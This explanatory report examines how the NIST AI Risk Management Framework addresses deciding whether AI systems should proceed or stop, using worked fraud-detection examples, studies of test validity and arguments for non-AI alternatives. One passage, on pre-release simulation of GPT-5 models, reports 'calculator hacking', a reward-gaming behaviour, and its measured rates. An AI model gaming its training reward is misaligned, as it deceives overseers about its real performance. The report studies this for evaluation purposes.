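# Deciding whether AI development or deployment should proceed under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

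## What the NIST framework is and where it speaks of stopping

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST works mainly on measurement and technical standards and has no power to license or ban a company's AI. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, describes NIST's job in this field as developing voluntary standards, guidelines, best practices and risk-management frameworks with interested parties.

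Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency wrote it after a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts. It is intended for organizations of any size in any sector. NIST defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, given a set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. This definition covers spam filters, loan-scoring models and large chatbots.

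Most of the framework concerns how to manage risk in a system that goes ahead. A smaller number of provisions concern the more basic decision of whether to build or release the system at all, and when to stop. The framework is voluntary, so a company that disregards these provisions faces no penalty from NIST, although other law may bind it, and NIST tells users to follow any existing regulations on risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of Part 1, acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself create the accountability, culture and incentives that effective risk management depends on.

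### The four functions

The framework has two parts. Part 1 explains how to think about AI risk and what makes a system trustworthy. Part 2 is the Core, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) organizes into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function contains categories, and each category contains numbered outcomes called subcategories, such as MANAGE 1.1 or GOVERN 1.7. There are 72 subcategories.

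Suppose a bank is considering software that scores loan applications. The Govern function covers the whole organization's policies, training, inventory of AI systems and lines of responsibility. The bank would use it to settle who may approve a scoring system and who answers for the result. Staff would then use the Map function to record the context of the particular system: what it is for, who will use it, which laws apply, whom its mistakes could hurt and how badly. NIST expects this work to yield enough knowledge for an "initial go/no-go decision", so the bank could drop the project before training a model.

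In Measure, the bank gathers evidence by testing how often the software refuses applicants who would have repaid, whether that rate differs between groups of applicants, and how the software handles applications unlike any in its training data. NIST wants such tests done before deployment and regularly during operation, with people who did not build the system taking part in the assessments. In Manage, the bank acts on what it has learned by deciding whether to proceed, ranking the risks, choosing a response to each, and monitoring the system once it is running.

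The bank does not have to work in that order. NIST states that the Core is not a checklist, lets users select among the subcategories, and expects them to return to earlier functions as conditions change. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests voluntary actions for each subcategory. This flexibility makes the framework usable for a small firm, but it also allows an organization to adopt the AI RMF in good faith, pick thirty subcategories that suit its resources, and leave out every one that bears on stopping.

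### Risk, risk tolerance, residual risk and TEVV

NIST defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. A chatbot that misstates a shop's opening hours every day poses little risk because each error does little harm, while software that recommends a lethal drug dose once in ten thousand prescriptions poses a great deal. NIST gives no formula for combining the two factors. Its general definition covers good consequences as well as bad, which is why the provisions on stopping repeatedly use the phrase "negative risk".

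Risk tolerance is an organization's readiness to bear risk in order to reach its objectives. A film-recommendation service can accept suggestions that miss a fifth of the time, but a hospital would refuse that error rate in an alarm for cardiac arrest. NIST does not prescribe a level. It points organizations to the law and the norms of their sector, and where neither settles the matter it tells them to "define reasonable risk tolerance" for themselves. In a companion roadmap, NIST lists methods for developing risk tolerances as work still to do, along with ways to measure whether the framework is effective. It also acknowledges in Part 1 that where nobody has resolved how to specify tolerances, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable. This is a weak point for any decision to stop, because the decision depends on comparing risk with tolerance, and the organization that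 wants to launch sets the tolerance itself.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organization has taken measures against it. If a loan officer reviews every refusal that the bank's software recommends, the wrongful refusals that the officer misses are residual risk. NIST defines the term in two slightly different ways. Part 1 uses the International Organization for Standardization's wording, "risk remaining after risk treatment", while MANAGE 1.4 uses "the sum of all unmitigated risks". A risk that the bank has reduced but not removed counts under the ISO wording, but a hurried reader of MANAGE 1.4 could leave it out because the bank has mitigated it. The ISO wording is the safer guide to whether a system should proceed, since safeguards seldom remove a risk entirely.

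TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, the checks that show how a system performs. Verification confirms that the system meets its specification, and validation confirms that it serves its intended use. The bank might run its software on past applications whose outcomes it knows, confirm that the results meet a written accuracy requirement, and then try the software in one branch alongside human officers. NIST cautions that risks measured in a laboratory or other controlled setting may differ from those that emerge in real operation. It also cautions that an organization's inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. A clean test report is therefore weak evidence of safety if the tests could not detect the harm in question.

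### The provisions on proceeding and stopping

The eleven provisions that bear most directly on stopping are spread across both parts of the framework, which has no chapter on the subject. The table paraphrases them in the order they appear.

| Provision | Place in the framework | What NIST asks of the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Cease clause | Part 1, under "Risk Prioritization" | Cease development and deployment safely when negative risk is unacceptable, until risks are sufficiently manageable |
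| GOVERN 1.7 | Part 2, numbered outcome | Have procedures for decommissioning and phasing out systems safely |
| GOVERN 2.3 | Part 2, numbered outcome | Have executive leadership take responsibility for decisions about development and deployment risks |
| Initial go/no-go decision | Part 2, introduction to Map | Decide from knowledge of context and impacts whether to design, develop or deploy |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Part 2, numbered outcome | Demonstrate that the system is safe, that residual negative risk is within tolerance, and that it can fail safely |
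| MANAGE 1.1 | Part 2, numbered outcome | Determine whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed |
| MANAGE 1.3 | Part 2, numbered outcome | Plan responses to high-priority risks, such as mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting them |
| MANAGE 2.1 | Part 2, numbered outcome | Take into account the resources that risk management needs, along with viable non-AI alternatives |
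| MANAGE 2.3 | Part 2, numbered outcome | Follow procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Part 2, numbered outcome | Be able to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use |
| MANAGE 4.1 | Part 2, numbered outcome | Carry out monitoring plans that include appeal and override, incident response and decommissioning |

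The cease clause is the framework's most direct statement on stopping, and it is in the explanatory part, outside the numbered outcomes. This placement has no legal effect, since the whole text is voluntary, but it could matter a good deal in practice. An organization that converts the framework into a list of controls, or an auditor who checks one, will naturally work from the 72 subcategories, and none of them contains an instruction to cease.

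The numbered outcomes come close to requiring a stop but do not require one. MANAGE 1.1 calls for a determination of whether development or deployment should proceed, but it gives no condition under which the answer must be no. MEASURE 2.6 has something like a condition, since it compares residual risk with tolerance, but it does not specify what should happen when a system fails the comparison. For that, a reader has to go back to the cease clause or to the introduction to Measure, where NIST lists removing the system "from design, development, production, or use" as one option when the characteristics of a trustworthy system conflict. Both passages are explanatory text, not numbered outcomes.

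### The revision in progress

Version 1.0 is still in force, but NIST says on its framework pages that it is revising it. NIST also notes that the White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

None of these words appears in the cease clause or the other ten provisions in the table. The deletions would mainly affect the category GOVERN 3, which prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. Under one of its subcategories, GOVERN 3.1, a diverse team should inform decisions about risk throughout a system's life. Removing that subcategory would change NIST's advice on who takes part in a decision to proceed, but not on the decision itself. However, NIST's notice does not limit the update to these deletions, so the provisions on stopping could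 still change.

NIST appears not to have released a draft of the revised framework as of early December 2026. Several commercial websites describe an "AI RMF 2.0" as already published, which contradicts NIST's own pages.

### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

NIST's newest publications use a different name for AI. On September 22, 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super". Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that he signed an executive order to that effect a week later. Executive agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" as far as the law permits.

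The order changed the name but not the systems it covers. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that SI covers whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, meaning a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. That is almost word for word the definition in the AI RMF, so the bank's loan-scoring software would count as SI. Giella notes that in technical usage superintelligence typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, which the federal term does not imply. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a federal bank regulator, applies the federal term to systems for credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

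According to Wiley Rein, documents from before the order keep their wording unless later government action modifies them, so the AI RMF keeps its title. The legal definition may still change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

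NIST began to adapt at once. It posted a statement that it was updating its communications, and its AI topic page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), though the page's menu still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". An October bulletin, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists "super intelligence" with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains among the disciplines that technology risk management spans. A November 2 bulletin, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), also uses the new vocabulary to describe a workshop held in May, four months before the order. The "SI incidents" are attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

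Government usage remains mixed. Giella found both terms on State Department and Department of Energy pages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Anyone looking for federal guidance on AI from late 2026 onward has to search under both names.

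## Deciding whether a system achieves its purpose and should proceed

Under MANAGE 1.1, an organization answers two questions about an AI system: whether it fulfills its "intended purposes and stated objectives", and whether to go ahead with developing or deploying it. A system can achieve its purpose and still be unfit to deploy. For example, a bank's loan software could predict defaults as well as the bank hoped but turn away so many creditworthy applicants that the bank ought not to launch it. During development, failure to achieve the purpose is not necessarily a reason to stop, because every unfinished system falls short of its purpose and it is often sensible to keep working on it.

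NIST's *Manage*, which contains the Playbook's advice on this decision, describes formally weighing a system's negative risks against its benefits as standard practice and notes that AI may be the wrong solution to a given problem. It doesn't specify how much benefit justifies a given risk, so each organization has to decide for itself how many wrongful refusals a given saving justifies. NIST suggests documenting the system's goals, how its technical specifications fit them, and whether its metrics are consistent with those goals and with ethical and compliance constraints. The list doesn't include the decision itself or the reasons for it, so an organization could answer every documentation question under MANAGE 1.1 and still have no record of why it went ahead.

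### What goes into the determination

The organization records the system's purposes when it documents context under MAP 1.1. NIST's *Map*, the Playbook chapter on that function, adds that the record should define "minimum functionality", the least that the system must do. A system can almost always meet a vague purpose such as "reduce fraud", since stopping one false claim a year would be enough. A test can show whether it meets a specific purpose, such as "catch at least three quarters of fraudulent claims".

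Benefits and costs come from MAP 3. The costs include the non-monetary costs of the system's errors, and NIST recommends asking who could be harmed, when and how. It also suggests comparing performance with a human baseline, though in Part 1 of the framework it concedes that human baselines are hard to construct because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people. A comparison with a non-AI method also belongs at this stage.

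Test results come from the Measure function. Under MEASURE 2.3 the organization demonstrates performance in conditions similar to deployment, and under MEASURE 2.5 it shows that the system is valid and reliable. Validity includes what NIST's *Measure* calls construct validity, meaning that an indicator measures the concept it claims to measure. If an agency trains a fraud model on the cases its investigators chose to pursue, the model may learn whom investigators suspect rather than who commits fraud. A high score on more cases of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

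MEASURE 2.6 then adds the condition that the system be safe and its residual risk be within tolerance. A draft of this provision referred to a "deployed product". In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), five researchers objected that this wording could imply that safety testing can wait until after launch. The final text refers to the system "to be deployed".

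MEASURE 2.6 does not prescribe a response when a system fails that comparison, but the cease clause in Part 1 calls for a safe stop when negative risk is unacceptable. Under MAP 1.5, NIST's Playbook suggests identifying a maximum tolerance above which the organization will not deploy the system, or will retire it early. Writing this number down before testing turns MEASURE 2.6 into a rule for stopping, though the organization still chooses the number.

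### The early go/no-go decision and the later determination

The initial go/no-go decision comes after Map, when there may be nothing to test yet, so it relies on forecasts. The determination in MANAGE 1.1 also uses measurements. Early on, reviewers can reject a task that no model could perform or a setting too open-ended to manage, but they need measurements to find out that a model wrongly flags 5% of honest people when its designers expected 1%.

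For the early decision, NIST says an organization may consider a no-go if mapping the risk is prohibitively difficult. Part 1 of the framework cautions that an unmeasurable risk is not necessarily a high one. The two passages are compatible because an organization can decline to build a system whose danger it can't determine without claiming that the system is dangerous. However, "may consider" is a weak instruction, and a project team with a deadline will find it easy to consider a no-go briefly and then proceed.

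NIST also wants go/no-go decisions to remain independent of stakeholders' vested financial or reputational interests. That is easier early on, because by the later determination the organization has paid for data, engineers and computing, and somebody's reputation depends on the launch. This is a good reason to set the goal and the risk tolerance at the Map stage, before anyone knows which values the system would meet.

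Neither decision is final. The Playbook recommends regularly evaluating the costs of failures to inform go/no-go decisions throughout the system's life, and continuing to track risks and benefits after launch.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A model gives each claim a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The agency aims to catch 75% of the fraud and will tolerate up to 2,000 wrongful flags. It tests two thresholds.

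| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True flags, out of 1,000 fraudulent claims | 800 (80%) | 600 (60%) |
| Wrongful flags, out of 99,000 honest claims | 4,950 (5%) | 990 (1%) |
| True flags as a share of all flags | 14% | 38% |
| Goal of at least 750 true flags | Met | Missed |
| Tolerance of at most 2,000 wrongful flags | Exceeded | Met |

The system achieves its purpose at the lower threshold but fails MEASURE 2.6. Using the stricter threshold keeps its risk within tolerance, but then it no longer achieves its purpose. Since neither setting allows a yes to both questions in MANAGE 1.1, on this evidence the agency should not deploy the model, although it may have good reason to continue development.

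Overall accuracy would have hidden all of this. A program that flags nobody would classify 99% of claims correctly, more than the model does at either the lower threshold (94.9%) or the stricter one (98.6%).

A threshold between the two might satisfy both conditions, but the agency would need another test to find out. If it applied the lower threshold to a random three quarters of claims and the stricter one to the rest, it would catch exactly 75% of the fraud and wrongly flag 3,960 people, nearly twice the tolerance. A single intermediate threshold would have to catch at least as much fraud while wrongly flagging far fewer people.

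As a further safeguard, the agency could have caseworkers review every flag at the lower threshold before it acts, and count only the flags they uphold. To meet both conditions, caseworkers would have to clear at least 2,950 of the 4,950 honest claimants while wrongly clearing no more than 50 of the 800 fraudsters. That standard is demanding but testable. It would be less honest to raise the tolerance to 5,000 after seeing the results. The framework doesn't forbid this, but a dated record of the original figure would at least reveal the change.

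Britain's Home Office tried to detect cheating on English exams with no limit on wrongful accusations. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the testing company ETS used voice recognition in 2015 to find people who had sat the exams for others. ETS classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas, though it lacked the expertise to validate these results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%, and 3,600 of the 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions won.

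### Three hard cases for "intended purpose"

A system can do what its designers specified and cause harm by doing it. The UC Berkeley researchers give the example of social-media algorithms that learn to maximize engagement by serving extremist content or disinformation. Such a system has arguably failed if the company wanted satisfied users and used engagement only as a stand-in. MANAGE 1.1 allows for this reading because it lists intended purposes and stated objectives separately, and a system can meet the objective while defeating the purpose. The fraud model at the lower threshold, however, does what the agency both stated and intended, yet harms 4,950 people whose treatment was never part of the goal. The agency would account for that harm only when answering the second question, whether to proceed.

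A system that does not work should not go into service, even if its failures are harmless. Suppose a program meant to route a town hall's mail to the right department guesses at random, so the clerks soon ignore it. Its residual risk is close to zero and it would easily pass MEASURE 2.6, but it costs money and delivers nothing. Organizations do not always reject such systems. According to Raji and colleagues, New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition program after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Harmlessness also depends on nobody relying on the system. A hospital alarm that never sounds injures no one directly, but patients suffer if nurses have stopped making their own checks.

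It is harder to decide whether a general-purpose model achieves its purpose, because its developer cannot list every use in advance. A large language model, for example, can draft a contract, write software or discuss a rash. The UC Berkeley researchers raised this problem with NIST in September 2022, citing the models BERT, CLIP and GPT-3. They warned that focusing on a single intended use could mean overlooking both benefits and risks, and asked the agency to write "purposes" and "uses" in the plural. The final text of MANAGE 1.1 uses the plural, but the Playbook still uses "intended purpose".

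The plural helps, but it leaves open whether a model must achieve all its purposes or only some. The most workable reading is to make the determination separately for each use. The Berkeley researchers similarly wanted organizations to identify uses so that they could disallow those with unacceptable risks. A company might then approve a model for drafting letters but bar it from advising on medication. NIST also recommends narrowing a system's scope, because the risks of an open-ended public chatbot are difficult to map and measure, while a chatbot that follows a fixed path with templated answers is much easier to assess.

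This approach suits a business that deploys a model for a known task. It suits the model's developer less well, because others will use the model in ways the developer never tested. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that representative evaluations are difficult to design, which makes it hard to say anything definite about the functionality of general-purpose systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have largely organized their safety policies around dangerous capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), those policies commonly require developers to evaluate capabilities before safeguards are applied and analyze the residual risk afterward. These steps resemble MEASURE 2.6, but they don't address whether the system achieves its purpose. The policies also typically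 lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, so comparing the residual risk with a tolerance remains largely a matter of judgment.

### The argument that many systems do not work

Raji and colleagues argue that people debating AI tend to skip the first half of MANAGE 1.1. Those who write ethics guidelines, study fairness or warn about misuse mostly assume that a system does its job, then ask whether it does so fairly or safely. Raji and colleagues argue that a product has to work before there is much point in weighing its benefits and drawbacks, and that one that doesn't work does not belong on the market.

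Their evidence comes from a public repository of AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals compiled. From more than 800 entries, they selected 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology itself had reportedly caused harm. One example is MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud and which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, one of the people it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

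The authors sort failures into four groups, and an organization that followed the framework would have a chance to catch each at a different point:

- **Impossible tasks.** Some systems attempt what no model can do, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others need data that do not exist: predictive policing would require an accurate record of where crimes occur, and police data also reflect where officers patrol and which victims report. Here the early go/no-go decision should suffice, since no test result could rescue the project.
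- **Engineering failures.** Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with disabilities from records so poor that the team had to discard two thirds of them. Checks on data and validity under Measure should find such faults.
- **Failures after deployment.** Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. A test on good photographs would have missed this, and a test under MEASURE 2.3, in realistic conditions, might have caught it.
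- **Communication failures.** Amazon promoted its facial recognition product with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%, then told critics that police should use 95% or 99%. A buyer has to make its own determination, at the settings its staff will really use.

The cases show that organizations have repeatedly deployed systems that failed at basic tasks, sometimes with grave consequences. They can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, because they were selected as failures from a list of reported problems. They also end in 2021, before large language models came into wide use, and today's models can do many things that those systems could not.

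Functionality is also hard to define, as the article acknowledges. "Fitness for intended use" is an incomplete definition because some intended uses are impossible. Living up to the vendor's claims is incomplete because the vendor may have claimed too little to solve the problem. Meeting stakeholders' expectations is too broad because it includes nearly every ethical complaint. In the fraud example, whether the model "works" also depends on a 75% goal that somebody chose. Still, the argument gives a practical reason to answer the questions in MANAGE 1.1 in order, because a system with no benefit cannot justify any risk and a failure to perform is often easier to demonstrate than an injustice. NIST appears to have taken the point seriously, since it lists the article among the references for MEASURE 2.3.

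### How far tests before launch predict performance in use

Both parts of the determination rely on tests, and test results can mislead simply because the mix of cases in the test data differs from the mix in use. If the invented benefits agency had tested its model on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent, 94% of flags at the lower threshold would have been correct. In use, where 1% of claims are fraudulent, 14% of flags at that threshold are correct.

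A similar problem arose with a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the software company Epic had supplied to hundreds of hospitals. Raji and colleagues report that outside researchers tested the model and found it poorly calibrated for other hospital settings. *RISED* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate clinical AI before launch, describes this as the standard example of testing that missed real-world failure, and notes that Epic revised the model in 2022–2023. It adds that, more generally, accuracy on held-out data does not measure whether deployment will improve care.

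*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios, named the likely conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever sources they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action.

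Much of the trouble arose in the conversations between users and models. In 16 of 30 transcripts examined, the user's first message left out necessary information, and users often failed to pick out the correct suggestions they received. Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual tests, predicted this. In several cases a model scored above 80% on matching exam questions while its users scored below 20%. When other language models played the patients, they did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to real people's. The three models are old by the standards of late 2026, but medical knowledge was not what held them back. A higher exam score therefore would not show that a newer model has solved the problem, and a new trial with people would be needed.

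Developers can make better forecasts when they test on realistic material. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI tried on its GPT-5 series. The researchers took real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, then compared the counts with what happened in real traffic after release.

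For misbehaviors whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Across all the categories, including those the older test did not cover, it was right 84% of the time. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, because many rates barely changed, but it was more useful where behavior did change.

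Whether such a forecast is good enough depends on how close the system is to its limit. If the benefits agency's estimate of 990 wrongful flags were too low by a factor of two, the true figure would be 1,980, just inside the tolerance of 2,000. If it were too low by a factor of five, the true figure would be 4,950, well over the tolerance. An organization whose forecasts could be this far off should require a wide margin before it concludes that residual risk is within tolerance. The type of outcome being forecast also matters. Williams and colleagues measured how often a model misbehaves, which bears on MEASURE 2.6. Bean and colleagues came closer to the question of purpose by measuring whether people ended up better off, and simulated users failed to predict that outcome.

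Some gap between test results and performance in use will remain however good the tests become. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that organizations have time to test only some of the tasks a system will meet, and that human intuition is a poor guide to the rest because AI systems' abilities are uneven. It proposes estimating a system's underlying capabilities and comparing them with what each new task requires, much as one can predict that a high jumper who can clear two metres will fail at three. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that tests before launch cannot fully anticipate how users will change their behavior in response to a system or what new uses they will find for it.

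An organization that decides to proceed therefore needs to plan, before launch, how it will check that decision later. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and operating conditions may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the start. The benefits agency would learn about many of its wrongful flags through appeals, but to find out how much fraud the model misses, it would also have to investigate a random sample of the claims the model had passed.

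## Choosing a non-AI alternative or building nothing

A fraud model that met its goal and stayed within its risk tolerance would still be a poor choice if a cheaper or safer method did the job as well. This comparison falls under MANAGE 2.1, where NIST wants organizations to take into account "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" that could make harm less likely or less severe. MANAGE 1.1 covers only the system's own purposes and risks.

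### The wording of MANAGE 2.1

NIST does not define "viable" or tell an organization to adopt an alternative that proves better. The Playbook suggests giving risk teams the resources to consider manual, semi-automated and procedural methods, and to catalog designs that failed in the past. It also suggests documenting whether internal teams have enough power and resources and how stakeholders will take part, but an organization could do both without naming an alternative.

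MANAGE 2.1 also comes late in the Core, after the determination to proceed. Comparing AI with non-AI alternatives is more useful during Map, whose findings NIST expects to inform an initial decision about "the need for an AI solution".

The NIST framework covers benefits and costs in MAP 3 and names alternatives in MANAGE 2.1, but it gives no procedure for comparing options. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025), a guide for public agencies from the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, is too harsh when it says the framework covers risk at length but neglects cost, benefit and fit.

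### Four alternatives to a complex AI system

An agency looking for fraud could use a simpler statistical model, such as a points score that a clerk adds up from four or five facts about a claim. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which well-designed formulas of this kind were about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. It also reports that the credit-scoring company FICO chose simpler regression models, which are easier to interpret, after finding that complex ones did only slightly better. A computer that calculates such a score is arguably still an AI system under NIST's broad definition, but that label matters less than whether staff can check the score and a claimant can dispute it.

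A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote, for example flagging any two claims that name the same bank account. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities set priorities by category, such as age group or work in health care, rather than ranking individuals by their predicted risk of death. Wang and colleagues argue that this let people debate the priorities and plan for their turn. But they also cite Johnson and Zhang, two advocates of prediction, who point out that rules rely on crude cut-offs, that officials seldom test whether rules work, and that interest groups can lobby for a favored category.

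Changing the human process may reduce the need for fraud detection. Srinivasan and Laird suggest two-factor authentication to protect against stolen identities, education to prevent fraud, and software that makes manual review easier. Wang and colleagues propose allocating scarce goods, such as research grants, by a partial lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, though they doubt that this would suit decisions such as setting bail.

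Building nothing means keeping the current process or giving up the task. An organization should measure how well the current process performs and include it in the comparison, because that process also makes errors.

An organization can also combine the options. A city could use a language model to interpret a resident's question and then return an answer that staff wrote in advance.

### A rule-based check in the fraud example

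Suppose the benefits agency tests a rule-based check on the same 100,000 claims. The check catches 55% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 0.8% of honest claims. The last column of the table gives the number of extra wrongful flags for each extra fraudulent claim caught, compared with the row above.

| Option | Frauds caught | Wrongful flags | Extra wrongful flags per extra fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
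| No check | 0 | 0 | – |
| Rule-based check | 550 | 792 | 1.4 |
| Model, stricter threshold | 600 | 990 | 4.0 |
| Model, lower threshold | 800 | 4,950 | 19.8 |

Judged alone, the stricter model wrongly flags fewer than two people for each fraud it catches. Compared with the rules, it catches 50 more frauds but wrongly flags 198 more people, or about four for each additional fraud. If catching a fraud saves $2,000, the additional detections are worth $100,000. The model is then worth having only if each wrongful flag costs the agency and the claimant less than about $505 combined, not counting what the agency pays to build and maintain the model.

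Neither method alone reaches the goal of 750 detections, but the two together might. Even if they never flagged the same honest person, they would wrongly flag 1,782 people, which is within the tolerance of 2,000. The combination would reach the goal if the rules caught at least 150 of the 400 frauds that the model misses. The agency can check this from test results it already has. Combining the methods will add little if both catch the same obvious cases.

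### Arguments for not building

In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, Baumer and Silberman (2011) argue that researchers in human–computer interaction should value a finding that something should not be built as much as a finding about how to build it. They reason that people handled many problems before computers existed, so a low-tech method may work equally well. For example, a gardener who wants to know where tomatoes will grow can ask a neighbor instead of using temperature sensors. They add that a new system may cause more harm than the situation it was meant to improve.

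The remaining premise is that designers tend to replace a messy situation with a version a computer can handle. A carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than a conventional one, but it leaves out battery disposal and does little to make the user consider a bicycle. A benefits agency could make the same mistake by building a fraud detector when most of its overpayments come from a confusing form.

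Srinivasan and Laird describe a more serious case of harm than any in the 2011 article. During the pandemic, California's Employment Development Department bought an AI system to detect fraudulent benefit claims. It led to 1.1 million claims being invalidated, more than half of them legitimate.

These premises give designers good reason to ask whether to build, but they don't settle the answer in a particular case. The neighbor may be wrong about the tomatoes, and a calculator that omits batteries may still help someone choose between two cars. Baumer and Silberman illustrate their premises, mostly with examples from environmental design, but do not test them. They also reject a general case against technology, and one of their closing recommendations is "Don't Stop Building".

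NIST's references for MANAGE 1.1 include *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (Barocas, Biega and colleagues, 2020), a one-page outline for a conference session. The implied reasoning is that researchers had concentrated on improving models and systems, but some systems should not exist even in improved form, so practitioners need grounds for refusing. The outline leaves those grounds open and provides no method for deciding whether to proceed. It does raise good questions, including who decides, since an engineer who objects to a project typically has no say, and what should happen after a moratorium.

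Wang and colleagues make a fuller case against a narrower target. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is one example. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a system is legitimate only if it achieves the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers claim for it.
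2. Seven recurring shortcomings undermine those claims.
3. The shortcomings arise from the method itself, so technical fixes cannot remove them without giving up what made the method attractive.
4. Developers and the organizations that deploy these systems should therefore have to justify each one, and critics should not have to prove harm again and again.

Basing decisions about people on predictions has several shortcomings. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a student may be likely to leave college because of a planned move, which extra support would do little to prevent. Developers often predict a proxy for what they care about, as when Optum's ImpactPro used the cost of patients' health care to represent their need for it. Training data may differ from conditions in use, and chance limits how well anyone can predict the course of a life. When groups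 differ in how often an outcome occurs, a well-calibrated model cannot give them equal rates of false alarms. Proper explanations and appeals reduce the promised savings. People also change their behavior in response to a score. A proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life gained would have weakened patients' incentive to protect their kidney function, since those whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get a transplant.

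To test how widely these problems occur, the researchers reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, identified 47 possible examples, and checked eight consequential ones against all seven shortcomings. They found concrete or partial evidence in all 56 combinations. Partial evidence could be a study of a closely related system or the researchers' own analysis, and they had only partial evidence for all seven shortcomings in the life-insurance tool Velogica. They attribute such gaps to developers' secrecy and a lack of research. These findings justify asking developers hard questions, but they are weaker support for the claim that no redesign could overcome the problems.

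The premise about legitimacy is also open to challenge, because a model can fall short of its sales claims and still be fairer than the officials it would replace. Wang and colleagues partly accept this. They allow that a system may be legitimate if no alternative, including shutting it down, would fix its shortcomings without causing other serious harm, and they see little wrong with low-stakes uses such as advertising holidays. They have also softened their wording, from "presumptively illegitimate" in the abstract of the 2023 draft to concerns that cause the category to "fail on its own terms" in the 2024 abstract.

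The benefits agency's model estimates whether a claim is already fraudulent rather than forecasting what the claimant will do, so it is not a clear case of predictive optimization. The objections about stand-in measures and appeals still apply.

### The cost of refusing AI

Refusing a system leaves the existing process in place, and that process may be worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment can be inconsistent, costly and biased. Suppose that caseworkers at the benefits agency, working without software, catch 400 frauds and wrongly flag 2,500 honest people. If the agency refused the stricter model, it would miss 200 more frauds and wrongly flag 1,510 more people than if it used the model.

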